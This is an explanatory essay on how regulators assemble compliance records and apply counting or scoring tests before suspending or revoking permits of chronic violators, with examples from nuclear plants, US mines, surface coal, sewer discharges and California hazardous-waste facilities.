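# Suspending or revoking operating permits for chronic violations in high-risk technologies

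## Permits, violations and the problem of the repeat offender

Many dangerous activities require a permit, such as running a hazardous-waste plant or a nuclear reactor and, in some places, putting driverless cars on public roads. The agency that grants a permit can usually revoke it, but revoking permits for every violation would soon close most of the industry. US roadside inspectors can check a truck for up to 899 different violations, and in 2016 they found an average of 1.1 per inspection, according to the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017). Regulators must therefore separate ordinary lapses from chronic non-compliance, meaning repeated or persistent violations that show an operator cannot or will not follow the rules.

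Inspectors might find thirty breaches at a waste plant in a year, such as late log entries, an outdated telephone number in the emergency plan and a training certificate missing from its file. If the manager corrects each one within days and no waste escapes, few people would want to close the plant, despite the large number of breaches.

The Pilgrim reactor in Plymouth, Massachusetts, had safety relief valves to release steam before the pressure could burst the reactor vessel or its pipes. Lochbaum (2015) recounts in *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief at Nuclear Plants* that control-room staff tried three times to open one of these valves manually in February 2013, and each time a downstream sensor gave no sign that it had opened. Maintenance workers replaced the sensor but did nothing to the valve. In January 2015, after a storm had forced the reactor to shut down,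 a second valve from the same set failed to open.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a special inspection team. The plant's owner, Entergy, argued that the valve problem had very low safety significance because two valves had stayed fully operable, two others would have worked at high pressure, and other equipment could do the same job. The NRC (2015) rated it "low-to-moderate", partly because the valves' history of degradation made failure more likely. It also found that Entergy could have prevented the 2015 failure by diagnosing the one in 2013. Even that rating moved Pilgrim to Column 4 of the agency's oversight scale, where Column 1 means routine inspection, because two earlier findings about unplanned shutdowns were still open and Entergy had not adequately identified their causes. The NRC never ordered the reactor to close. Its inspectors judged in 2016 that continued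 operation was acceptable, and the agency returned Pilgrim to Column 1 in March 2019, when the plant was already heading for decommissioning.

Pilgrim stands apart because its owner misread a warning and the same fault recurred, not because the problem was in hardware rather than paperwork. Paperwork violations can also be serious. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats a plant that ships hazardous waste without a manifest, the document that tracks the load, as a serious offender, because the whole system of control depends on some records.

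### The vocabulary

"Permit" here means any official permission to run a facility or deploy a technology under conditions, whatever its local name. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text), which governs how US federal agencies act, defines "license" just as broadly, including certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". The operator is the company or body that holds the permit and is responsible for what happens under it.

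A violation is a breach of a law, a rule or a permit condition. It remains an alleged violation until the operator admits it or a tribunal upholds it. Regulators find most violations through inspections, in which their staff visit a site or review its records. The frequency of inspections depends on the regime. US inspectors visit underground mines at least once a quarter and surface mines at least twice a year (Kelley and Roghanchi, *Temporal machine learning for predicting accidents and violations in the mining industry*, 2026). An inspector who finds a breach normally issues a notice of violation identifying the rule the operator appears to have broken. Under EPA's *Hazardous Waste Civil Enforcement Response Policy* (2003), a notice alone is informal enforcement, while formal enforcement compels compliance and adds a sanction. Abatement means correcting the violation within the time the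 regulator sets. EPA uses "returned to compliance" only for full physical compliance, so an operator that is still correcting a violation on schedule does not qualify.

If abatement fails or the same violations recur, the regulator can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit. A restriction limits the scale, place or manner of operation but leaves the permit in force. Suspension takes away the right to operate until the operator meets stated conditions. Revocation ends the permit permanently, and anyone who wants to run the plant again must apply for a new one. US federal rules mostly call this "termination". The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Procedure for Modification, Revocation and Reissuance, and Revocation Without Reissuance of Permits* also provides for "revocation and reissuance", which is closer to a renegotiation than a closure because it replaces one permit with another and reopens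 all its terms for comment.

An agency can also end a permit by refusing to renew it when it expires. US hazardous-waste permits last at most ten years, and the grounds for ending one early are also grounds for denying renewal. But if the operator has filed a complete renewal application on time and the agency has not decided on it by the expiry date, the old permit stays in force.

### A wide power and a narrow test

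On paper, regulators can revoke permits for far less than chronic non-compliance. Section 270.43 of the US hazardous-waste rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Termination of permits* (2010), allows termination for non-compliance "with any condition of the permit", for hiding or misrepresenting relevant facts, or on a finding that the activity endangers health or the environment and that only modifying or ending the permit will reduce the danger to an acceptable level. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller's 2023 copy has identical wording. The federal rules on underground injection, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, include the "any condition" ground too, as do South Carolina's rules on discharges into water, according to the South Carolina Department of Environmental Services' *NPDES Permit Cancellations and Terminations*.

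Taken literally, the clause allows an operator to lose a permit over one missing signature. It doesn't consider how many violations there were, how serious they were, or whether the operator has since corrected them. Virginia's water-permit rule contains both this broad ground and a much more demanding one. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Termination of permits*, the state may act on a violation that belongs to "a pattern of serious or repeated violations" and shows disregard for the law or inability to comply. The more demanding ground covers some breaches outside the permit, such as defiance of a court order. For a breach of the permit itself, the department never has to prove a pattern, because the next line of the rule lets it act on any breach.

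Minnesota's main pollution rule is drafted differently. One ground for revocation is that the operator has unresolved non-compliance and also refuses to undertake a schedule for resolving it (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2009). An operator that has broken fifty rules and fixed every violation can't lose its permit on this ground, and neither can one with a serious open violation that agrees to a timetable. (Concealment and danger that can't be removed are separate grounds, much as in the federal rule.) The ground also misses an operator that agrees to every schedule and keeps none, since it has refused nothing. Another Minnesota rule, *Revocation of Permit* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2014), closes this gap by covering a permit holder that is "unwilling or unable" to resolve the non-compliance. Neither rule deals directly with Pilgrim's problem, where the operator fixes something each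 time and the trouble returns.

Where the statute already allows revocation for a single breach, a test of chronic non-compliance only limits how the regulator uses that power. Under EPA's 2003 policy, for example, staff reserve formal enforcement for "significant non-compliers": violators that have exposed, or nearly exposed, people or the environment to hazardous waste, that are "chronic or recalcitrant", or that depart substantially from their permit or the rules. When staff weigh an operator's history, they give the most weight to similar violations and repeated violations at the same unit. Even then, revocation is only one possible sanction, alongside fines, permit changes and shutdown. The policy is a weak limit, though, because EPA states on its first page that it is not binding and gives no one an enforceable right, so an operator cannot go to court merely because the agency departed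 from it.

It is reasonable to draft the power so widely, because if a regulator had to prove chronic non-compliance before suspending or revoking a permit, the hearing would turn into an argument over how many breaches make a pattern, and the plant would keep running in the meantime. But operators cannot tell from the law when their permits are at risk, and an official could use the same clause to punish a critic or spare a friend. A published test, even a non-binding one, at least gives outsiders a standard for judging decisions.

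### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator with such a test can still close an operator that was safe enough or leave an incapable one running. The National Academies panel that reviewed the scoring system US officials use to identify dangerous trucking firms considered both mistakes. It wrote that officials should find the unsafe firms and avoid harming the safe ones, since a firm with a poor score can lose customers and, at the extreme, go out of business.

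Leaving an incapable operator running can lead to an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open, the reactor lost cooling water, and part of the core melted. Closing a plant can also cause harm, which is easier to overlook because it falls on people with no connection to the plant. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) measured this harm for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. NRC inspectors had identified 652 violations at its Browns Ferry plant between 1981 and 1984. The company stopped all three reactors there in March 1985, for roughly five years, and stopped its Sequoyah plant that August. Coal plants replaced the lost nuclear power about one for one. Severnini compared births in the eighteen months before and after, and found that babies in the counties with the dirtiest air weighed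 about 134 grams less than they otherwise would have. Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, a report on the later published version, put the drop near one coal plant at about 5 percent.

These figures show that closing a plant can do harm even when it is the right decision. They do not show that the shutdown was a mistake. Severnini could not count the accidents it may have prevented, and at Sequoyah the company's own contractor had concluded that the reactors could not be shut down safely in an emergency. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Rules 7850.5100* (2024) required the state commission, when choosing a sanction for a power plant, to consider whether the damage was correctable and whether suspension or revocation would impair the reliability of the utility's supply. The legislature repealed the rule effective July 2025.

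Closing a plant is worthwhile when *pM* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*M*, where *p* is the probability that the operator is incapable, *M* is the expected harm if an incapable operator keeps running, and *C* is the cost of closure, which society pays whether or not the operator is incapable. If the harm would be ten times the cost of closure, a 10 percent chance of incapacity is enough; if it would be only twice the cost, the regulator should be at least 50 percent sure. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and the calculation leaves out options between closure and continued operation, which are often the best ones. But it explains why a reactor and a small truck firm with equally bad records may deserve different treatment, and why anything that makes closure cheaper, such as spare generating capacity, lets a regulator act on weaker evidence.

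Setting a very low threshold for closing plants does not solve the problem. Severnini recounts that two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, called for the closure of that plant and fifteen other reactors. No US commercial reactor has since had an accident as serious, so closing all sixteen would have meant paying for fifteen closures that prevented nothing on that scale.

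### Why past violations count

The simplest reason to consider an operator's record is that it may predict future performance. Trucking has good data on this. Federal officials score firms in seven categories, mostly from inspection violations, and flag those that do badly compared with their peers. Firms with no flags had 2.69 crashes per 100 vehicles, while those with one flag had 4.26, those with two had 5.77, and those with five or more had 7.17. Some of this increase is built in, because one category is the firm's own crash history. The individual measures are also less predictive than the number of flags. The National Academies panel cites a finding by government auditors that only 13 of 750 types of violation had a clear association with future crashes, and firms flagged for driver fitness (licences, medical certificates and the like) crashed slightly less than average.

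In mining, too, a bad record is a fairly good sign of more violations and a weaker sign of injuries, at least for any specific kind of injury. Kelley and Roghanchi trained neural networks on the quarterly history of accidents and violations at US mines from 2010 to 2024 to predict whether a particular kind of accident or violation would occur at a mine in the next quarter. In underground coal, the best model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.740 for a common violation and 0.479 for a common accident. Scores for other mine types were lower, and much lower for accidents. Kelley and Roghanchi attribute the difference between violations and accidents partly to accidents being rarer and more random.

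A second use of the record is as evidence of a firm's ability and will to operate safely, whether or not any one violation causes harm. Federal trucking officials argue that a pattern of violations shows how much priority a firm gives to safety. A burnt-out marker light seldom causes a crash, but a firm that keeps running trucks with dead lights may be neglecting the brakes too. Regulators can act on this evidence even when the original hazard no longer predicts an accident. At Pilgrim, Entergy had replaced every relief valve with a different design by the spring of 2015, which removed that hazard, but the NRC still raised its oversight in September because of what the episode had revealed about the company's "program for identifying, evaluating and resolving problems".

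Chronic violations are also unfair to operators that comply, because meeting the rules costs money and an operator that skips the expense can undercut them. EPA's policy is for penalties to recover whatever the violator saved, plus an appreciable amount for the gravity of the violation. Where fines fall short of that, repeated violations can make business sense. At Browns Ferry, the NRC's fines came to $413,000, or about $630 for each of the 652 violations, a trivial sum for a company running the country's largest power system. The threat of suspension or revocation matters most when, as here, the operator can treat every fine as a routine expense.

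An operator that looks bad on one of these grounds may look fine on another. A forecaster would drop most of the 750 truck violations and keep the 13. Someone judging competence would look hardest at faults that came back after a supposed repair, however small. Someone concerned with fairness would give weight to any violation that saved real money, even one that was never likely to hurt anybody. The imaginary waste plant with its thirty clerical errors does well on all three grounds, at least in its first year. If the same thirty errors recur every year, the plant starts to look less competent, and EPA staff could no longer treat it as a minor violator, a status meant for firms without a history of non-compliance.

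A regulator dealing with chronic violations first assembles the record and decides which violations belong in it. It then applies a test, which may be a numerical trigger or a judgement about the operator's ability and will to comply, and weighs the repeated violations against any substantial compliance, meaning that the operator has met the rules in every respect that matters for their purpose. If action is still justified, the regulator chooses whether to restrict, suspend or revoke the permit. The operator must then have notice and a chance to answer. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, a US federal agency generally has to give notice before it starts proceedings to withdraw a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. In Minnesota, the operator has 30 days to request a hearing. If the regulator suspends the permit, it must also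 decide what the operator has to show before restarting.

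## Assembling the compliance record: which violations count

The same inspection reports can make an operator look like a chronic violator or an ordinary one, depending on which entries the regulator counts. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects US mines, for example, has had to defend its choices in public for decades. In 1977 Congress told the agency to act against mines with a "pattern of violations". It was responding to the Scotia mine in Kentucky, where methane explosions killed 23 miners and three inspectors in March 1976. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), the operator had been correcting serious violations and then letting them recur.

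A mine with a pattern of violations receives a formal notice. If inspectors find a serious violation within the next 90 days, they order miners out of the affected area until the operator has corrected it. They issue another such order for each further serious violation, until an inspection of the whole mine finds none.

### Severity and the look-back period

MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) defines a serious violation as one reasonably likely to result in a serious injury or illness. These can include training and record-keeping violations, which in the agency's experience can contribute to accidents, especially when an operator repeats them.

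The inspector first ranks a violation on site, using judgement to decide how likely it is to injure someone. Mine operators complained to MSHA that poorly trained inspectors applied the label where nobody was likely to be hurt. The ranking can change later if the operator disputes it in a conference with the agency. District managers approved those changes until recently. MSHA (2026) announced in September that a headquarters group would take over the conferences because districts had often handled similar situations differently. Two mines with identical conditions could therefore have ended up with different records.

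The look-back period also affects which violations count. MSHA reviewed 24 months of violations until 2009 and has reviewed 12 months since adopting its 2010 criteria. A long period dilutes the effect of one unusually harsh inspection, but it may reflect managers and equipment no longer at the mine. At an underground mine inspected once a quarter, one bad inspection can dominate a 12-month record. Operators raised this problem, but MSHA kept the 12-month period, suggesting that a mine with a sudden surge in violations might need a programme to address the causes.

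### Alleged or final: the 2013 mining rule

From 1990, MSHA counted only final violations (those admitted or upheld) towards a pattern, although the 1977 law did not require this. The agency wanted operators to know exactly which violations it would use. Labour unions opposed the restriction, and some commenters warned that it would encourage operators to challenge every serious citation (an inspector's formal charge).

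For almost 17 years no mine received a notice. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) reports that after MSHA introduced computer screening in 2007, district managers recommended notices for nine mines. Six escaped because government lawyers or the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent tribunal for mining cases, had modified the citations. MSHA had already issued a notice to one of the six but did not enforce it.

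The Commission's backlog of challenges grew from about 1,000 cases at the end of 2005, covering just over 4,000 citations and orders, to 10,730 cases covering close to 59,000 by January 2013. The average wait from challenge to decision rose from 214 days in 2005 to 601 days in 2011. Avoiding a pattern notice was not the only motive, since MSHA dates the surge in challenges to its 2007 revision of the system of fines. By the time a violation became final and MSHA could use it, it was often old. Joseph Main, then head of MSHA, argued that the agency should not have to wait months or years to protect miners (Claims Journal, *MSHA to Publish Pattern of Violations Final Rule*, 2013).

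The 1990 rule had also required a warning before any notice. A warned mine could avoid the notice by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30 percent or to the national average for similar mines. Between 2007 and 2009, MSHA sent 68 warnings to 62 operators. Of the mines still running at the next evaluation, 94 percent made the 30 percent cut. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because MSHA had picked these mines at the end of an unusually bad spell, though industry commenters saw it as proof that the warnings worked. Within about two years, 13 of the 62 had slipped far enough to deserve a second warning. MSHA concluded that the warnings encouraged some operators to improve just long enough to get off the warning list.

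The 2013 rule abolished both restrictions. MSHA now counts citations as soon as inspectors issue them, and sends no warning. It expects operators to check their standing on its website, which is updated monthly.

Operators objected that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without due process. They argued that an order to withdraw miners could threaten a mine's economic survival, and that MSHA could now issue one based on charges no independent body had reviewed. The agency replied that operators had notice through the citations and the website, and could dispute any citation with the inspector or the district manager. After a withdrawal order, they could ask the Commission for temporary relief, and it would review the request within 72 hours. MSHA also cited Supreme Court decisions allowing officials to act before holding a hearing when public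 safety was at stake, including one on suspending the licences of suspected drunk drivers.

In *Secretary of Labor v. Brody Mining, LLC* (Jordan, Young and colleagues, 2014), the Commission accepted this reasoning by four votes to one. Brody had received a notice listing 54 citations and orders, none of them final, and argued that a "violation" must mean a proven one. The majority answered that the same section of the law lets inspectors order miners out over violations that no tribunal has reviewed, and that it would be odd to demand more proof against repeat offenders. The majority also considered the risk of error. About 19 percent of contested serious citations in 2009 and 2010 had been thrown out or downgraded, but the majority reasoned that even if this happened to a third of Brody's 54, enough would remain to show a pattern.

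That argument is stronger for a mine far above the threshold than for one just above it. MSHA's lower minimum is 50 serious citations in a year, so a mine with 55, all contested, could expect about 45 to survive, which would put it below the minimum. Errors are also spread unevenly, because an inspector who overrates one hazard at a mine has probably overrated others there.

The dissenter, Commissioner Althen, made a different objection. He thought MSHA had time to hold a hearing before issuing a notice, because it takes more than a year to analyse a record and has other powers for immediate dangers. Brody's case gives this some support. The company asked for temporary relief on 4 November 2013, and a judge refused it on 21 November. Another judge later invalidated the notice, but ISHN's *Commission decision reinstates MSHA’s POV authority over Brody Mining* (2015) reported in October 2015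 that the Commission had reversed that ruling. According to Caruana, in *Commission overturns appeal on Brody POV case*, the judge had ruled before taking any evidence. Two years after the notice, there had still been no hearing on the evidence behind it.

Counting alleged violations is defensible for mines because each withdrawal order covers one area and ends when the operator fixes the problem. Counting them toward revocation, which is permanent, would be harder to defend. MSHA itself uses a separate record to set fines, counting only past violations that the operator has paid for or that have become final.

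Settlements complicate the record further, because the parties can negotiate over the record as well as the penalty. In a case the Commission decided in 2010, Aracoma Coal accepted 1,281 citations and orders after a fire killed two miners, and paid $1.7 million instead of the proposed $2.8 million. The agreement also let two mines follow voluntary improvement plans while MSHA withheld pattern warnings, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEVA 2006-654, et al*. The Commission let the agreement stand over one dissent. The violations were final and could count in principle, but MSHA agreed not to act on them for a time.

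### Contractors and new owners

A contractor's violation does not automatically go on the mine operator's record. MSHA's *Pattern Of Violations (POV) Procedures Summary* (2021) lists a citation issued to the operator "instead of an independent contractor at the mine" among the errors an operator may ask to have corrected. But operators remain responsible for duties the law places on them. Under MSHA's policy manual, if an off-site contractor cannot provide the rescue service a mine must have, inspectors should cite the mine for failing to arrange one. Without a rule like this, an operator could improve its record by contracting out its most dangerous work.

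When a mine is sold, the buyer could inherit a bad record it did nothing to create. To prevent this, MSHA counts only the current operator's violations, and it may postpone a notice while it checks whether a new owner is improving the mine. The sale must be genuine, because otherwise a chronic violator could clear its record by transferring the mine to a related company. Government lawyers help decide doubtful cases.

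Brody made this argument too. Its controlling owner had changed at the end of 2012, and the company had replaced many of its officers and managers and adopted a plan to reduce violations. The rate of serious violations fell in early 2013 but had returned to its old level by July and August. MSHA's review panel decided that the changes had not produced measurable improvement and recommended the notice.

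### One cause or ten violations

A regulator that records only the total number of violations cannot tell whether they came from one management failure or a repeated one. If an inspector finds ten conveyor belts without guards on the same morning because the maintenance manager never ordered any, the mine has ten hazards, each of which could injure someone, but only one management failure. If the inspector instead finds one unguarded belt a month for ten months, and the operator fixes each belt without checking the others, the total is still ten, but the evidence of chronic non-compliance is much stronger.

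The law doesn't necessarily treat violations with a common origin as one. In *Secretary of Labor v. Peabody Southeast Mining, LLC* (2026), a Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission case, inspectors had issued two separate orders over the same conditions. MSHA has also refused some commenters' request to limit patterns to repeated breaches of one standard, because several different violations often contribute to a dangerous situation. In practice it groups violations by hazard. Brody's 54 violations fell into four groups: ventilation and methane, emergency escape, the mine's roof and walls, and inadequate safety examinations. According to the Commission, a notice to Pocahontas Coal on the same day charged 24 roof and wall violations as one pattern and 16 emergency-preparedness violations as another.

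Grouping violations by hazard brings related failures together. The record also needs the dates of each citation and repair to show whether the operator had a chance to learn between one violation and the next.

### Exposure: allowing for the amount of inspection

Inspectors who spend longer at a site find more violations. If they spend 1,500 hours in a year at a large mine and find 60 serious violations, and 300 hours at a smaller mine and find 30, the large mine looks twice as bad on a raw count. But the smaller mine looks two and a half times worse when inspection time is counted, with 10 violations per 100 hours compared with 4 at the large mine.

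Commenters on the 2013 rule said that large unionised mines receive a disproportionate number of inspection hours and encourage miners to point out every violation. They argued that a long list of violations at such a mine is a sign that the mine is safer.

Rates are less reliable when the numbers are small. A third mine, with 4 violations in 40 hours, also has a rate of 10 per 100 hours. If violations turn up at random, its true rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 26, compared with about 7 to 14 for the mine with 30 violations. MSHA's first set of criteria therefore combines a minimum number of violations with rates per 100 inspection hours, though its second set uses counts alone.

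Dividing violations by inspection hours also assumes that inspection hours are roughly comparable. Inspectors who go straight to a section they suspect will find more violations per hour than those on a routine tour. At a site they visit constantly, inspectors may already have found the obvious faults, which would make its rate look better than its condition warrants.

### Errors in the database

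An error in the database can make a compliant operator look like a chronic violator. In February 2019 Abriol (2019), of California's Department of Toxic Substances Control, told a training conference that EPA's public website listed 193 facilities in the state as out of compliance with hazardous-waste law for three years or more. He asked how many of these listings were data errors, but his slides gave no figure. He said some violations had been garbled in transfer between databases. In other cases the regulator had never entered the date on which the facility returned to compliance, so a violation corrected within a week could stay open for years. Others were genuine, and the regulator had not enforced the rules. Insurers and potential business partners may consult these listings, so a mistake can cost a firm money even if no regulator acts on it.

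The same slides showed gaps in the other direction. In the year to June 2018, California's system listed 1,415 local inspections of large hazardous-waste generators, while the federal database listed 876. Someone relying on the federal record would not see any violations found in the missing inspections.

EPA's *State Comments on Frozen Data* provides newer evidence, as it records states' corrections to a fixed copy of the agency's 2025 enforcement data. For its air-pollution programme, Alaska identified two facilities missing from lists and five that should not have been on another. These corrections are small and concern a different programme, so they do not answer Abriol's question. EPA's *Known Data Problems*, archived in 2020, acknowledged that even a very small error rate would produce some visibly incorrect entries in such a large database.

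A faulty screening program can produce a wrong list even from accurate data. When the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined MSHA's screening in 2010, it found that the stored data were reliable but the program that searched them was faulty. Some queries could count citations that a tribunal had thrown out or that belonged to a previous owner. When the auditors ran the original and corrected programs on the same data, the original listed 17 mines and the corrected one listed 21, adding five and removing one.

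An error of this kind had already left the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia off the list of mines with a potential pattern of violations. MSHA discovered the omission eight days after an explosion there killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. It could not rerun its earlier lists with the corrected program because it had not kept copies of the old data. Operators have reason to report violations wrongly charged to them but not violations the agency has missed, so regulators have to look for omissions themselves.

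The record can also lag behind conditions in the mine. On 15 March 2010 an inspector at Upper Big Branch took samples to check whether the operator had spread enough powdered limestone to stop coal dust from exploding. The agency's laboratory finished testing them on 7 April, two days after the explosion at the mine, and the agency issued the citation on 13 April.

### Violations the operator reports itself

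Regulators depend on operators to report much of what goes wrong, and counting every report in full against operators gives them a reason not to report. During the 2013 rule-making, commenters warned that some mines would stop reporting injuries if the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) used them to identify patterns of violations. MSHA kept injuries among its criteria but acknowledged that its data showed no direct statistical correlation between citations and injuries. The lack of correlation weakens the case for counting injuries as evidence of violations, though they may still be evidence of danger.

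Suppose a disclosed violation adds *D* points to an operator's record, and a concealed one adds *H* points if inspectors find it, which they do with probability *q*. An operator that cares only about its record will disclose when *D* < *qH*. If both kinds add the same number of points, disclosing never lowers the expected total. If inspectors find one in five concealed violations, such an operator will disclose only if a disclosed violation adds less than a fifth as many points as a concealed one that is found.

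A discount that large is troubling for a serious violation, because the hazard is the same whoever reports it. It could also let an operator disclose the same fault every month and never fix it. The regulator could limit the discount to the first disclosure of a fault that the operator promptly corrects, and count recurrences in full. It can also raise *H*. One commenter on the mining rule proposed auditing injury reports whenever MSHA reviews a mine for a pattern of violations, and weighing any concealment heavily. The panel that reviewed Brody took a step in that direction by considering the company's failure to report injuries and employment accurately along with its violations.

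## Tests that count or score violations

Once a regulator has decided which violations belong in an operator's record, it can add them up and compare the result with a published threshold. US federal regulators do this for mines, surface coal sites and factories that discharge into public sewers. California does it for hazardous-waste plants, and Texas does it for most sites that need an environmental permit. In each of these regimes, crossing the threshold requires or allows the regulator to review the operator, and officials then decide what to do, so no permit ends automatically.

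The tests differ in what they count and, even more, in what they divide the count by. Dividing by the number of inspections, for example, adjusts for frequent visits, but a bad record then improves with every inspection that finds no violations.

### Mines: citations per inspection hour

At least once a year, MSHA screens every mine against two sets of criteria. A mine that meets every criterion in either set may receive a pattern notice. Set One has four criteria, all covering the most recent 12 months:

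- at least 50 citations or orders for serious violations;
- either eight or more of these per 100 inspection hours, or a finding of "high" negligence or "reckless disregard" in at least 25 percent of them;
- at least 0.5 elevated citations or orders per 100 inspection hours;
- a measure of injury severity above the figure for all mines of the same type and classification.

Elevated actions go beyond an ordinary citation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pattern criteria* lists them as orders for failing to correct a violation, citations and orders for an "unwarrantable failure" to comply, orders withdrawing untrained miners, and orders over an imminent danger.

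Suppose a mine has 60 serious citations in a year. If inspectors spent 700 hours there, the rate is 60 ÷ 7, or 8.6 per 100 hours, and the mine meets the rate criterion. If they spent 800 hours, the rate is 7.5 and the mine does not meet it. Inspectors could have found nothing serious in the extra 100 hours, or spent them where nobody was working.

The negligence alternative partly offsets this because it doesn't depend on hours. If inspectors marked 15 of the 60 citations as high negligence, the mine meets the second criterion at either 700 or 800 hours. It would still need a worse injury record than its peers and four elevated actions, since 0.5 per 100 hours comes to 3.5 over 700 hours and 4 over 800.

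The injury criterion is the oddest of the four. A mine with 90 serious citations, 30 elevated orders and no injuries cannot qualify under Set One, even if it has coal dust that could explode.

Set Two covers some of these cases. It requires at least 100 serious citations or orders and at least 40 elevated ones in 12 months, regardless of inspection hours or injuries. This matters most at large mines. A mine where inspectors spend 5,000 hours a year would need 400 serious citations to meet the rate criterion in Set One, but only 100 to meet the citation minimum in Set Two. The mine with 90 citations and 30 elevated orders still meets neither set.

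Few mines meet the criteria. According to the US Department of Labor, none did in the screening for the 12 months to 30 November 2024, the first such result since 2021. The department had announced that Mine No. 39 in West Virginia met them in the previous screening, and MSHA then considered mitigating circumstances. The absence of qualifying mines could mean that mines were complying better or that the thresholds are too high to catch the worst of them, and the screening alone isn't enough to tell which.

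### Surface coal: the number of inspections

A separate federal agency regulates the damage surface coal mines do to land and water, and it uses the same phrase, "pattern of violations", for a different test. *Suspension or revocation of permits*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the agency's director find a pattern based on two or more federal inspections of a site within any 12-month period. The director must review an operator's history once inspectors have cited it for breaking the same or related requirements on three or more inspections within 12 months. If the review finds a pattern and the operator was at fault, the director must issue a show-cause order, which requires the operator to explain why it should keep its permit.

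This test counts inspections with violations, so the number of violations found on any one visit hardly matters to the trigger. Finding one blocked drainage ditch on each of three visits triggers the mandatory review, even if the operator cleared each ditch the same day, but finding ten in one morning does not. The test therefore detects recurring failures that a raw total misses.

When inspectors have found violations in two inspections but not three, the director has discretion. Under the rule, the director must consider how many violations inspectors cited on more than one occasion, both of the same or related requirements and of different ones, and how far the violations were "isolated departures from lawful conduct". Failure to correct even one violation on time also prompts a review of the operator's history.

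This test is weak because it doesn't account for how often inspectors visit. Two equally careful operators might each have a 20 percent chance, on any visit, of a citation under the same group of requirements. The one visited four times a year would have about a 3 percent chance of reaching three citations, while the one visited twelve times would have about a 44 percent chance. Since three citations trigger only a review, and the director can decide that the violations were isolated, a false alarm harms the operator less than it would if the trigger led straight to suspension.

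Where a state runs its own approved programme, citations by state inspectors do not count towards the total, though the director may use them as evidence that a failure was wilful or unwarranted. An operator with many state citations could therefore have no federal violations on record. But the rule attributes contractors' violations to the permit holder, unless the permit holder proves deliberate sabotage.

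### Sewers: the share of measurements over the limit

Factories that discharge into public sewers must keep pollutants below set limits, and the regulator has measurements as well as inspections. The federal rule, 40 CFR 403.8, defines "chronic violations" as those in which 66 percent or more of all measurements of the same pollutant over six months exceed the limit. HRSD's *Significant Non-Compliance Criteria* (2025), from a Virginia sewer authority, and SD1's *Definition of Significant Noncompliance*, from a Kentucky one, give the same figure. So does an older wording in the Office of Water Programs' *Water and Wastewater Terms Beginning S*, a university glossary.

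The excess can be of "any magnitude", so a measurement 1 percent over the limit counts as much as one ten times over. Four high measurements out of six, or two out of three, make 66.7 percent and qualify as chronic, while three out of five make 60 percent and don't. Taken literally, the test is also met by a single high measurement if it is the only one taken in the six months.

A companion test for larger excesses applies when 33 percent or more of the measurements reach the limit multiplied by a set factor, which is 1.4 for some pollutants. Either test, or any of several other grounds in the rule, puts a factory in "significant noncompliance".

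Even when used together, the two tests can flag a factory with a lower average discharge and pass one with a higher average. Suppose the limit is 10 milligrams per litre and the factor is 1.4. Factory A has four readings of 10.1 and two of 5, which makes it a chronic violator even though its average is 8.4. Factory B has three readings of 13.9 and three of 9, averaging about 11.5. It passes both tests because only half its readings exceed 10 and none reaches 14, yet it discharges about a third more of the pollutant per litre than Factory A. Counting violations does show that Factory A exceeds its limit most of the time, but it is a poor guide to how much harm either factory does.

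A factory that takes its own samples can also lower the percentage by taking extra ones on days when the process is running cleanly. If four of six readings are high, one extra low reading brings the share down to 57 percent. The requirement to count "all of the measurements taken" prevents a factory from leaving out high readings but not from adding low ones.

For plants that discharge directly into rivers and lakes, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for Category I Permit Effluent Limit Violations* (2020) counts months instead. A violation is chronic when the plant exceeds its monthly average limit in at least four of six months. The proportion is almost the same, but the denominator is always six, so extra clean samples can't increase it, though they can still bring a month's average under the limit.

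### California: an average score per inspection

California's Department of Toxic Substances Control (DTSC) scores about 75 operating hazardous-waste facilities every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Definitions and Applicability* limits the score to "Class I" violations, the state's term for serious ones. Minor violations don't count. A Class II violation becomes Class I, and so counts, if it is chronic or the violator is recalcitrant.

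DTSC gives each violation an initial score based on the potential for harm and on how far the facility departed from the requirement. The matrix in DTSC's *Violations Scoring Procedure* (2019) is:

| Potential for harm | Major deviation | Moderate deviation | Minimal deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Moderate | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Minimal | 15 | 6 | 2 |

DTSC adds 25 percent to a violation's score for the second instance, 50 percent for the third, and 100 percent for the fourth and any later one. According to the law firm BakerHostetler, the earlier instances must fall within the past three years or the past three inspections, whichever is longer. They must also come from separate inspections, so ten identical violations found in one inspection are not repeats.

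DTSC adds up the violations from each inspection to get an inspection score, then averages a facility's inspection scores over the past ten years. The ten-year period ends well before the scores come out. According to DTSC's *Violations Scoring Procedure* (2023), the 2022 scores were issued on 30 September of that year and covered inspections from 2012 to 2021. A facility scoring below 20 is "acceptable", one scoring from 20 up to but not including 40 is "conditionally acceptable", and one scoring 40 or more is "unacceptable". If a facility is conditionally acceptable, DTSC can require outside audits, restrict activities, add conditions or shorten the permit. An unacceptable score starts a process that can end in revocation.

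A facility with five inspections scoring 0, 25, 60, 0 and 35 has a total of 120 and an average of 24, which is conditionally acceptable. One more inspection with no violations lowers the average to exactly 20, still in the middle band. A second clean inspection lowers it to 17.1, which is acceptable. After five clean inspections the average is 12, although the total is still 120.

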